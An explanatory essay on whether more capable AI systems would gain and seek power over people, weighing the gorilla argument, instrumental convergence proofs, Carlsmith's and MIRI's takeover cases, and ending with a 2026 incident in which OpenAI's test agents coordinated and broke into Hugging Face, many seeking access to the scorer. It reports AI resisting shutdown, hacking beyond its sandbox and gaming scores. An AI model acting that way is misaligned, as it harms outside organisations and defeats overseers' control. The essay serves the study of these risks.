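METR examined Anthropic from the inside in autumn 2026 and estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as it used to, though the investigators would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably crossed its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", though the company had said only that it might soon do so. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

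Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The forecast for 2027 also depends on the speed-up continuing, and agents still lack the kind of judgement needed to choose a promising line of research.

Other routes require even less ability. To escape correction, a system needs to be good at getting around computer security, but it doesn't need unrelated skills such as music. To make a hospital or bank dependent on it, a system needs to do a few jobs there well enough that the institution no longer keeps the staff who did them. The feed on X shifted its users' political attitudes even though it could not do any human job.

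The threshold is also too high because people have reserved some tasks for themselves. The American president must be a natural-born citizen aged at least 35, so a machine can't hold the office however well it might govern. A model might predict perfectly whether a patient would agree to an operation, but its prediction would not be her consent. Marrying, voting and sitting on a jury are also reserved for people. If doing everything includes these tasks, machines could surpass people at every skill without ever meeting the threshold, and people could lose control of their future while still holding every office.

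Laws can change, and customs can change sooner. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so a person was still legally responsible for the job. Whether a person also makes the decisions depends on how often Rama or his officials overrule Diella.

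## Does being more capable bring power over others?

Diella became a minister because Edi Rama appointed it. Many people who worry about AI expect that far more capable machines would gain power through their ability, without anyone appointing them. As evidence, they usually cite what happened to other animals. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, but people decide whether gorillas keep their forests, and the obvious explanation is that people are more intelligent.

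Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls this the "second species" argument. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People control the world more than any other species does, because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology.
2. AI systems will become better than people at the tasks by which people gain and keep that control.
3. Some of these systems will act autonomously, with large-scale goals that conflict with people's goals.
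4. When a more capable group's goals conflict with a less capable group's, the more capable group ends up in control.
5. Humanity will therefore become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose control of its future.

Step 3 is about what machines would want, and it could be false even if step 4 is true. Ngo applies step 4 only to AI systems, but the comparison with animals supports that step only if something like the general rule holds.

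The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison its best-known name, the "gorilla problem", in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. The problem, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, is whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The phrase covers both status (supremacy) and control (autonomy). Edoardo Campanella, discussing Russell's book in the Taipei Times, thinks people should care more about keeping their autonomy.

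The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a version with a single premise, that AGIs would be like a second advanced species "more powerful than humans", and the conclusion "That's scary." He says it is "very far from airtight logic" and calls it an intuition pump, a story that brings out a gut reaction. He also assumes that the machines would be more powerful, which Ngo tries to derive from their being more capable. Carlsmith's fuller case, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), uses six premises and relies on the further claim that agents with bad objectives would have reasons to seek power.

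### Brains or culture?

Individual intelligence explains less of human dominance than the comparison with gorillas suggests. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, and Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's society has accumulated discoveries over thousands of years and coordinates through banks and the internet. Grace thinks that without these advantages, human-level intelligence gets you "nearly nothing".

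There are real cases like Alice's. In 1861 the explorers Robert O'Hara Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in inland Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived on fish and a fern called nardoo. The explorers also ate nardoo, but probably didn't prepare it safely. They were presumably no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, but they didn't know what the Yandruwandha's ancestors had worked out.

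Living among knowledgeable people is not enough either. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a baby chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their son. Gua learned to eat with a spoon but never learned to speak. Taking up a culture requires some kind of intelligence, so the objection counts against the slogan that cleverer minds win, but much less against Ngo's argument, which includes coordination and technology from the start. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, also include "coordination abilities" in their version of the argument.

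Machines might well gain the advantages of culture too. They can learn from far more writing than anyone could read in a lifetime, and developers can copy a trained model quickly, whereas every new surgeon has to train from the beginning. Grace points out that people also learn by copying habits, and that a factory contains knowledge that even its owner may not be able to explain. Her best guess is still that AI systems would be better than people at using humanity's stock of information and at coordinating.

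An AI system can inherit human knowledge more easily than social position. What Bob can do depends on whether anybody employs him, pays him or listens to him. An AI system could have all of Bob's knowledge without anybody employing it, paying it or listening to it. If it writes an advert, its owner gets the fee.

A machine twice as clever as anyone else would not get technology that was twice as good. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace notes that the arrival of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician, did not drastically shorten it. This is a good reason to doubt that a single, slightly superhuman machine could overpower everybody, but a weaker reason to doubt that a hundred thousand of them could, and copying makes it much easier to get that many.

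### Cleverer animals and cleverer people

AI Impacts points out that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but have never ruled them. This refutes a simple rule that intelligence brings dominance. But elephants and moths hardly compete for anything, and elephants can't build up technology over generations, so the example is a poor guide to what would happen if two technological species wanted the same land. AI Impacts also notes that a calculator is better than everyone at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. Ngo's wording avoids this problem because he refers to the tasks that keep people in control, which require more than arithmetic.

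Among people, too, the most intelligent are seldom in charge. Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, an advantage that falls far short of world domination. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, argues that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived, while defining it as skill with abstract ideas would wrongly lead us to expect physicists to run the world.

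Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, although having many inventors like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than one AI to outthink humanity.

Grace doubts that people are too alike for differences in intelligence to matter much, and uses chess ratings to explain why. She puts the gap between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 points, and the gap between an amateur and somebody moving at random at anywhere from 400 to 2,800. So the human range may be wide compared with everything below it. But we can infer little from this about how much room there is above the human range, which matters more for machines.

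Grace and Young also object that powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonies eventually became independent. This is a decent reply to predictions of extinction, but it is less reassuring about control, since Britain ruled large parts of India for well over a century and Indians lost their say without dying out. The British also needed Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who could stop cooperating, and Indians such as Gandhi could learn English law as well as any Englishman. People might have neither advantage over machines that did not need their labour and remained much more capable than them.

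Superior software doesn't usually disempower its owners either. A chess program on a phone can beat the world champion, and the phone's owner can still delete it. But the program pursues nothing beyond the board, so it tells us little about systems that are both general and autonomous. (People might also lose control by leaving too many decisions to good software, but the software would not have to overpower anyone.)

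Companies are a closer comparison, because they pursue goals and can do things that no individual could. Grace rewrites the usual argument for AI risk with "corporation" in place of "AI" and finds that the argument would make corporations look deadly too. People mostly keep companies under control, partly by making them compete. But companies are also made of people, who can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. A company that had replaced its staff with AI systems would lose that safeguard, unless the systems would do the same.

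### Who holds the off switch?

The biggest difference between the two cases is that people design AI models, choose how to train them, own the chips they run on and supply the electricity, whereas gorillas had no such power over early humans. Developers can also test a model thousands of times before they release it, and withdraw it afterwards. Campanella stresses that humans arose by chance, whereas people are making AI on purpose, and infers that its future is up to us.

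In 2015, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reply to the idea that people could switch off a superintelligent AI. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he asked why chimpanzees haven't "flicked the off switch to humanity". He answered that people are intelligent adversaries who foresee threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligent agent would be much better at this than we are.

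Bostrom is right that an off switch is useless if your opponent can stop you reaching it. But chimpanzees never had humans under their control and would have had to hunt them down across whole continents, while the developers of a new model begin with every copy of it in their own data centres. His reply is therefore fairly weak for a new system in a closed laboratory, but much stronger for one that has spread to computers its developers can't find, or one that hospitals can't do without.

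Somebody also has to notice in time that the switch is needed. Campanella, following Russell, warns that people would not know where the point of no return lay. Developers design an AI and choose its training, but they don't decide exactly how it turns out, and Ngo considers the existing tools for shaping its goals inadequate. Still, people start with a large advantage that no other animal had, and the comparison with gorillas leaves it out.

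### Capability without power

Advantages of this kind are central to "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that power matters rather than intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they split the "slippery" idea of intelligence into capability and power, and reject the view that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI.

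A diagram by Narayanan and Kapoor traces a chain from greater capability to greater power, and from there to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who fear superintelligence treat capability and power as almost the same thing, and so concentrate on the last link. Narayanan and Kapoor want to break the chain earlier, through institutions, incentives and regulation. Even a model capable of running a power station can't do so until somebody connects it to the controls. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems. For example, a hospital's rule that only doctors may prescribe still applies after the hospital buys a more capable model.

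Their definition of power is close to what Bales calls the power to do things, which everybody can gain at once. Even if greater capability did give AI systems more of this power, that alone would not give them power over people.

Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people on their own. Similarly, Grace wrote in 2022 that an AI agent making art would be much faster than an artist of 2015 but perhaps hardly faster than one with the newest tools. She thought agents would keep an advantage mainly in quick work, where stopping to use a tool takes too long. This exception might be serious in a cyberattack or a battle.

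*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a group known for forecasting very fast progress, is the best published reply. Part of it defends the idea of superhuman intelligence by comparing intelligence to size. Nobody can say for certain whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Similarly, nobody can settle whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew. This is a good answer to the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare. But a jumbo jet is also larger than the pilot who controls it, so the comparison does not show that intelligence brings power.

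The group's point about adoption is more damaging. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They found that tools for predicting crime or child maltreatment, for example, mostly still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a sepsis-prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. AI Futures Project replies with a survey finding that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without any decision by their hospital. This doesn't show that doctors have lost power, since a doctor who asks for a second opinion is still in charge. But it does suggest that limits outside the systems are weaker than they look, because the people who are supposed to follow them can bypass them.

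Those limits would also have to hold up against opposition. AI Futures Project agrees that auditing and monitoring help while AI is close to human level, but thinks they would fail against something far more capable. It borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, and everyone else. He says a good password will usually protect you from everyone else, but nothing will protect you from Mossad. But Mossad has a state behind it, with money and agents abroad, which a brilliant hacker working alone lacks. The comparison therefore works only if the AI has already turned its capability into resources, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

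One reader replied to Patel that an AI might combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and run as thousands of cooperating copies. Even if power comes from trust, winning trust is partly a skill, and machines might learn it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But the AI Futures Project sees no reason why progress should stop at the human level, because exceptional people have often surpassed what looked like the limit.

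But power rarely depends on persuading people to act against their interests. If a system saves a company money, the company has a good reason to give it access to the accounts. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about persuasion, AI systems could still gain a great deal of power by being useful.

### What bees get from beekeepers

Sam Altman wrote in 2015, in another passage that AI Impacts quotes, that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. Most species don't seek dominance, and many live alongside others in ways that suit both. In Ethiopia, grazing monkeys called geladas let wolves wander through their herds, although a wolf could easily take an infant. The wolves mostly hunt rodents, and seem to catch more of them among the monkeys. People could destroy honeybees but keep them in hives for their honey and pollination. Biologists call relationships that benefit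 both species mutualism. Many other species avoid each other, as people and jellyfish mostly do.

Greater capability need not lead machines to conquer people. It makes conquest easier, but it also makes cooperation and avoidance easier. Machines could also negotiate with people, which people cannot do with ants. If some physical work were awkward for machines, they might pay people to do it.

This would stop working if machines had a cheaper source for everything people could offer. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could pull a plough as well as ever, but tractors did it for less than the cost of the horses' feed. People would be in a similar position if machines could do every useful job for less than a person needs to live on. Unlike horses, people own property and make laws, but property and laws would protect people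 only as long as the machines respected them.

People and machines could not avoid each other if they needed the same things. People have cleared orangutans' forests to grow palm oil, without any ill will towards orangutans. We live peacefully alongside a huge number of species, but we want almost nothing that most of them need. Machines would need electricity and perhaps land, which people need too, so our coexistence with other species is only limited reassurance.

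Even a lasting mutualism might not leave people in control. The beekeeper decides where the hive stands and how much honey to take, however well the bees are doing. Like Butler's tame humans, people might live comfortably under such an arrangement but have no say in it.

### Possible or likely?

These objections don't refute the claim that greater capability makes domination possible. If machines became better than people at organising, inventing and winning trust, people could no longer count on superior ability to stay in charge. They would have to rely on the machines' goals, or on limits the machines couldn't get round.

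A comparison with animals is far from enough to show that greater capability makes domination likely. Only one species has built up advanced technology over many generations, so there is only one case to learn from. Neanderthals are a doubtful second case. They disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after our ancestors had spread into Europe, but researchers still disagree about why, and it isn't clear that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

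Ngo claims only "a significant chance" that AI systems would gain control if people made no concerted effort to prevent it. In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, he is less sure that agents much more intelligent than people would have misaligned, large-scale goals than that they would gain control if they did. He also says the outcome depends on how fast AI develops, how transparent and constrained the systems are, and how well people cooperate. His greater confidence about control is reasonable if the gap in ability is enormous. If the machines are only a little better than people, their access to money, computers and allies probably matters more than their intelligence, and people initially decide how much access they get.

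## Would capable, autonomous systems try to take control?

A machine that could take control might still have no reason to. Most adults could rob a child, but hardly any do. People who expect machines to try usually rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain means, such as survival, resources and power, are useful for almost any final goal.

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early case that such systems would try to take control. His opening example, quoted in *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro wrote that unless its designers took special care, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other computers to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for other people's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because it can't win games while it is off and more computers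 would let it search more moves. Omohundro called such drives "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in 2012. He argued that some things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Keeping one's goals is the least obvious of these. If a machine whose goal is to make paperclips lets somebody reprogram it to destroy them, there will probably be fewer paperclips, so the machine has a reason to resist.

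The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014) wrote that there was no reason to expect a human "lust for power" in machines, but that nearly all goals are easier to meet with more resources. It added that machines would not automatically acquire a human sense of fairness or compassion either.

Training can produce agents that take control of useful things without any direct reward for it. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. The game is much weaker evidence about whether AI systems would seek power over people, partly because nobody was trying to discourage the agents from taking the ramps.

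### Six premises

Instrumental convergence is only part of the case for expecting a catastrophe. Carlsmith's 2021 report sets out the whole case in six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
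2. People will have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways, and together do more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will go far enough to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently.
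6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Dung (2024) gives a shorter version of the argument, covering the period up to 2100, in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*. Dung argues that companies will be able to build AI capable of disempowering humanity, and will do so. Some of it will be misaligned and will try to disempower humanity because doing so is useful for many misaligned goals. Both versions depend on AI having the wrong goals, but not on it hating anyone.

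Carlsmith gives two reasons why the right goals might be hard to instil. The first is that developers often reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, an AI system rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. The second is that even a perfect reward might not be enough, because training selects systems that behave well and does not directly choose their goals. Evolution favoured people who passed on their genes, but people also want many things that don't help them do so, and many use contraception.

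Most misalignment would not threaten humanity. Carlsmith imagines a system that should send electricity to two towns but sends it to only one during certain storms. This could be very harmful, but the system isn't trying to gain power. It would be much more dangerous if it also hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries, or stopped engineers from overriding it. Carlsmith's key hypothesis is that capable planners with bad goals will usually seek power in ways like these, because power would help them achieve those goals.

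In April 2021 he put the chance that all six premises were true at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Both estimates predate ChatGPT. The probability falls quickly when several premises must all be true, so someone who gave each of the six a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance of all six at just under 5%. Such figures are personal judgements, and as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out, there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

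### A choice between shutdown and carrying on

An agent that places no value on survival could still want to stay switched on. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to outcome A, or continue and then choose outcome B or C. We know nothing about what it wants, so we treat every ranking of the three outcomes as equally likely. A comes first in two of the six possible rankings, and B or C comes first in the other four, so the agent has a two-in-three chance of continuing.

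If continuing keeps n outcomes open, there are n + 1 outcomes altogether, and each is equally likely to be the favourite:

P(continue) = n / (n + 1)

With nine outcomes open, the agent continues 90% of the time, and with 99 it continues 99% of the time.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result of this kind. It defines power, roughly, as how well an agent could expect to do from its present position, averaged over many possible goals. For example, if the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck with one outcome can expect a value of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two can expect 2/3.

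Turner and colleagues then compare actions that lead to separate sets of possibilities, such as continuing to operate and shutting down. They consider cases where the set reached by continuing contains a copy of everything shutdown leads to, with the outcomes relabelled. They prove that if any assignment of rewards to outcomes is shuffled in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour continuing as favour shutdown. This is what they mean by "most" reward functions favouring keeping options open. The result applies widely because a shutdown state usually leads to no other state.

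The proof is about agents that always make the best possible choice for their goals. Turner and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to the systems people actually train, and they make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking by AI might become plausible.

The result in the small example depends almost entirely on the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training makes 99% of agents prefer outcome A whenever an operator asks for shutdown, and leaves the other 1% with random goals, the chance that an agent continues is 0.01 × n/(n + 1), which stays below 1% however many outcomes are open. Training could also have the opposite effect. An agent that has learned to finish its tasks no matter what will favour "task finished", which usually requires it to continue, so it might resist shutdown nearly every time. In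 both cases, the effect of training on the agent's goals matters far more than the number of outcomes.

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to take training into account. As Clark reports, they argued that an agent that learns some goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument is closer to how AI is really developed, but still requires an assumption about which of the compatible goals the agent learns.

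The answer also depends on how we count outcomes. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most goals would now favour Dreamland. In the small example, we could similarly let the agent choose one of nine screen colours to shut down with. If we count each colour as a separate outcome, the agent continues only two times in eleven. No sensible agent would care about the colour, but if we rely on that fact, we need to know what the agent cares about before we can learn anything from the counting.

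### Biases and gaps

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow also starts with randomly chosen desires, and finds that they bias an agent towards certain choices but don't guarantee them. According to Clark, Gallow finds a bias towards preserving one's desires and another towards choices that leave more choices later. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, and concludes that we should give at most even odds that such an agent will act to promote its own survival.

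This seems to conflict with the two-in-three figure, but the small example assumes that continuing leaves more choices, a bias Gallow accepts. Surviving doesn't always leave more choices, since a robot locked in a safe might last for decades and be able to do almost nothing. According to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce the agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

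Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the idea that AI agents would seek power by default. He models agents that always maximise their expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results, weighted by how likely each is. If one situation lets an agent do everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first situation also extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and may give something up or take some risk to reach it.

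Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict which of two an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof uses an example that is easy to picture as a prize draw with three prizes. An agent may have one of two powers. With a veto, it removes one prize and leaves the other two with a 50% chance each. With a boost, it raises one prize's chance to 60% and leaves the others with 20% each. If a prize the agent likes is worth 1 and any other is worth 0, its expected utility is:

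| Agent | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Likes two of the prizes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Likes only one | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the bad prize, while one that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good prize. We can't say which power an agent will choose unless we know which kind it is.

The difficulty shrinks when an agent can get near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power attracts agents with nearly any goal, unless they are already content or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. Tarsney therefore thinks we may learn a lot from instrumental convergence about an AI system with a good chance of dominating everyone, but rather little about one with many rivals, for which seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet life.

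Like Bales, Tarsney notes that one agent's power need not come at another's expense, even when it is absolute. If friends ordering a pizza are all so meek that they would accept any topping anyone suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. People or machines compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

### Useful to have, or worth taking?

Thorstad thinks many writers move too quickly from what would help an agent to what it will do. He distinguishes three claims. The first is that power might raise the chances of achieving many goals, the second is that agents with many different goals might therefore pursue it, and the third is that they might pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but most of the arguments Thorstad examines support only the weaker ones.

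He uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Carlsmith considered a similar objection in 2021, that most people don't seem especially hungry for power. He replied that few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Both are right about people. But robbing a bank harms others, unlike picking up the cheque, so the comparison depends on whether a machine would care about that harm.

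Thorstad thinks that language models give some grounds for hope. Stuart Russell had imagined a machine that was told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gave everyone alive tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave the same goal to GPT-4o, by then already an old model, and asked whether it would do this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is a good answer to people who expect machines to take instructions absurdly literally, but it is weak evidence about what machines will do, because a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Carlsmith made the same point in 2021, writing that the difficulty lay in getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want, rather than to understand them.

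Good goals might not be enough to keep people in control. Clark imagines a machine that sincerely aims at human welfare. Killing everyone would defeat its purpose, but it might still want to stop people from overruling it. It could do this by influencing the few officials able to switch it off, which would barely reduce humanity's total welfare. Clark's argument applies only to a machine that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in correction. A machine that was unsure what people wanted would have a reason to keep them able to correct it. So Thorstad's claim that a power-seeking agent might want to benefit humanity is more reassuring about extinction than about control.

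Carlsmith has since become more demanding himself. In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and that having some incentive to seek power is not enough. He compares an AI system to an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would then have to live on the run. Her decision depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how likely she is to succeed, how bad it would be to fail, and how happy she is in her job. These factors fit into a rough inequality, in which seeking power pays if:

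p(A − I) − (1 − p)F > S

Here p is the chance of success, A is the value of the power gained, I is the agent's dislike of what it would have to do to gain that power, F is how bad failure would be for the agent, and S is the value of its best alternative. Suppose A is 100, I is 10, F is 50 and S is 60. With a 50% chance of success, the left side is 20, which is less than S, so the agent doesn't try to take over. With a 99% chance, the left side is 88.6, so it does try, even though its goals haven't changed. If the agent were already nearly content, with S at 95, it wouldn't try in either case.

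The risk therefore depends heavily on whether a single AI system could take over easily. An agent that was almost sure to succeed would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had many ways to take over, it could probably find one it didn't object to. Carlsmith considers such an easy takeover disturbingly plausible if AI improves extremely fast, but far from certain. Slightly weaker systems would already be guarding computers and watching for trouble, and rival companies would have powerful systems of their own. Relying on those systems is also risky, because they might join the takeover or each stop obeying people separately.

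### MIRI's case that disaster is the default

MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is much more pessimistic. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods. MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon.

MIRI argues that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as pursuing a goal. Long projects keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them must keep finding ways round them. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics whenever its opponent interferes but keeps playing to win. For a more general machine, people who wanted to change its goals or shut it down would be obstacles too.

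MIRI argues that developers can't reliably choose a superintelligent machine's goals because they "grow" AI systems through training rather than designing them. Unless those goals happened to include human welfare, the machine would have uses for the land, energy and materials that keep people alive. People would also be potential rivals, if only because they could build another superintelligence. MIRI expects the machine to win any conflict with people. It suggests picturing the machine as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people and so do nearly two hundred years of thinking each week.

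Not knowing what such a machine would want doesn't make a good outcome as likely as a bad one, though some people argue that it does. MIRI compares their argument to saying that you have an even chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. But this comparison is another counting argument, and it works only if training picks goals roughly as a lottery picks numbers. MIRI's better argument is that training rewards behaviour and gives developers no way to check the goals behind it, so the 90% figure depends much more on the difficulty of alignment than on instrumental convergence.

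MIRI also doubts that developers could find out by testing whether a system would try to take control. It argues that how someone uses power in a board game, when they know you are watching, is weak evidence of whether they would abuse great power. The agent in the numerical example above illustrates the problem, since it behaves well when its odds of success are even and badly when they are 99%. Researchers could learn more if they could create situations in which a system believed it would succeed, or read its goals directly, but MIRI thinks such methods are nowhere near good enough.

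A figure above 90% requires great confidence at every step, about 97.5% for each even if there are only four. MIRI might reply that many routes lead to the same end, so blocking one hardly helps. This is reasonable for a machine that already has bad goals and overwhelming abilities, because it could try many plans and would need only one to work. But the reply doesn't help show that the machine will have bad goals in the first place. MIRI has a serious argument that it might, but not one strong enough to justify so much confidence.

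### Machines without lasting goals

Autonomy gives a system more opportunity to act on bad goals. A passive expert system with bad goals could still give misleading advice, but a person would have to act on each piece of it. An agent with an email account, some money and a week without supervision can take many steps before anybody looks. Autonomy doesn't supply a goal that would make power useful, though. A thermostat, for example, can run all winter without anyone's approval, but controlling a second building wouldn't help it regulate the temperature of the first.

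In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith writes that an AI system would also have to make plans and stick to them, and that seeking power would have to be among the plans it considered. He adds that it would have to care about results in the world for long enough to gain power and then use it. A system with ten minutes to finish some code might benefit from hacking into more computers, but it might not have time. Stockfish considers only moves on the board, so seeking power is not among its plans.

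The argument therefore largely doesn't apply to a competent system without lasting goals. Such a system could translate a contract or look for a tumour in a scan, and then stop. Carlsmith thinks people could probably get a great deal of useful mental work from systems like this. Developers could also keep the goals but remove the interest in survival. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference between shutting down sooner and shutting down later. Clark accepts that his own argument would not apply to an agent with such gaps in its preferences.

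Customers may want AI systems to do long jobs, such as Carlsmith's examples of helping a company grow over five years and managing a retirement portfolio. MIRI would say that any system able to do such work must pursue goals stubbornly. But a system that does a long job need not keep pursuing its goal after the job ends. A builder may spend two years overcoming obstacles to a bridge and still stop if the client cancels it, because he sees the client's wishes as part of the job. Whether developers can reliably train a machine to have that attitude is again the problem of alignment.

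Lasting goals could also appear without anybody asking for them. Carlsmith suggests that a system trained to be harmless might come to care about reducing harm in the distant future, which would give it a reason to want power now. A group of systems might pursue a goal that none of them has alone, just as nurses working in shifts can carry out a week-long treatment. If developers link many short-lived AI systems this way, Carlsmith's argument applies to the whole group.

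An AI system with only short-term goals could still seize power in small ways. In ten minutes it probably couldn't take over a bank, but it could use a password that somebody had left in a file.

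## What have AI systems done when left to act on their own?

In July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI, without being asked to, used other people's passwords to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In several other incidents that became public in 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations, mostly during tests of their hacking skills. These cases are the best evidence so far of what AI systems do when left to act on their own. It is less clear why they do it, since an agent that breaks into a computer may be seeking power, using forbidden means to finish its task, or trying to get a good score.

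### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. But about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of those joined an attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

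OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands in 41 places in Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. On 19 July agents in other test runs gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

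Most agents in the test never took part in the discussion on the board. Those that did usually had a task that was probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90% of them soon joined in. As far as METR could tell, all the agents ran on two models, and about 95% ran on one of them, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. This is therefore more like putting one person in the same situation several hundred times than like hundreds of people each deciding to commit a burglary.

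### What were the agents after?

Agents write out their reasoning as they work. METR used AI to sort the reasons that appeared in the writing of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other attempts | 89 |
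| Shared computers or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

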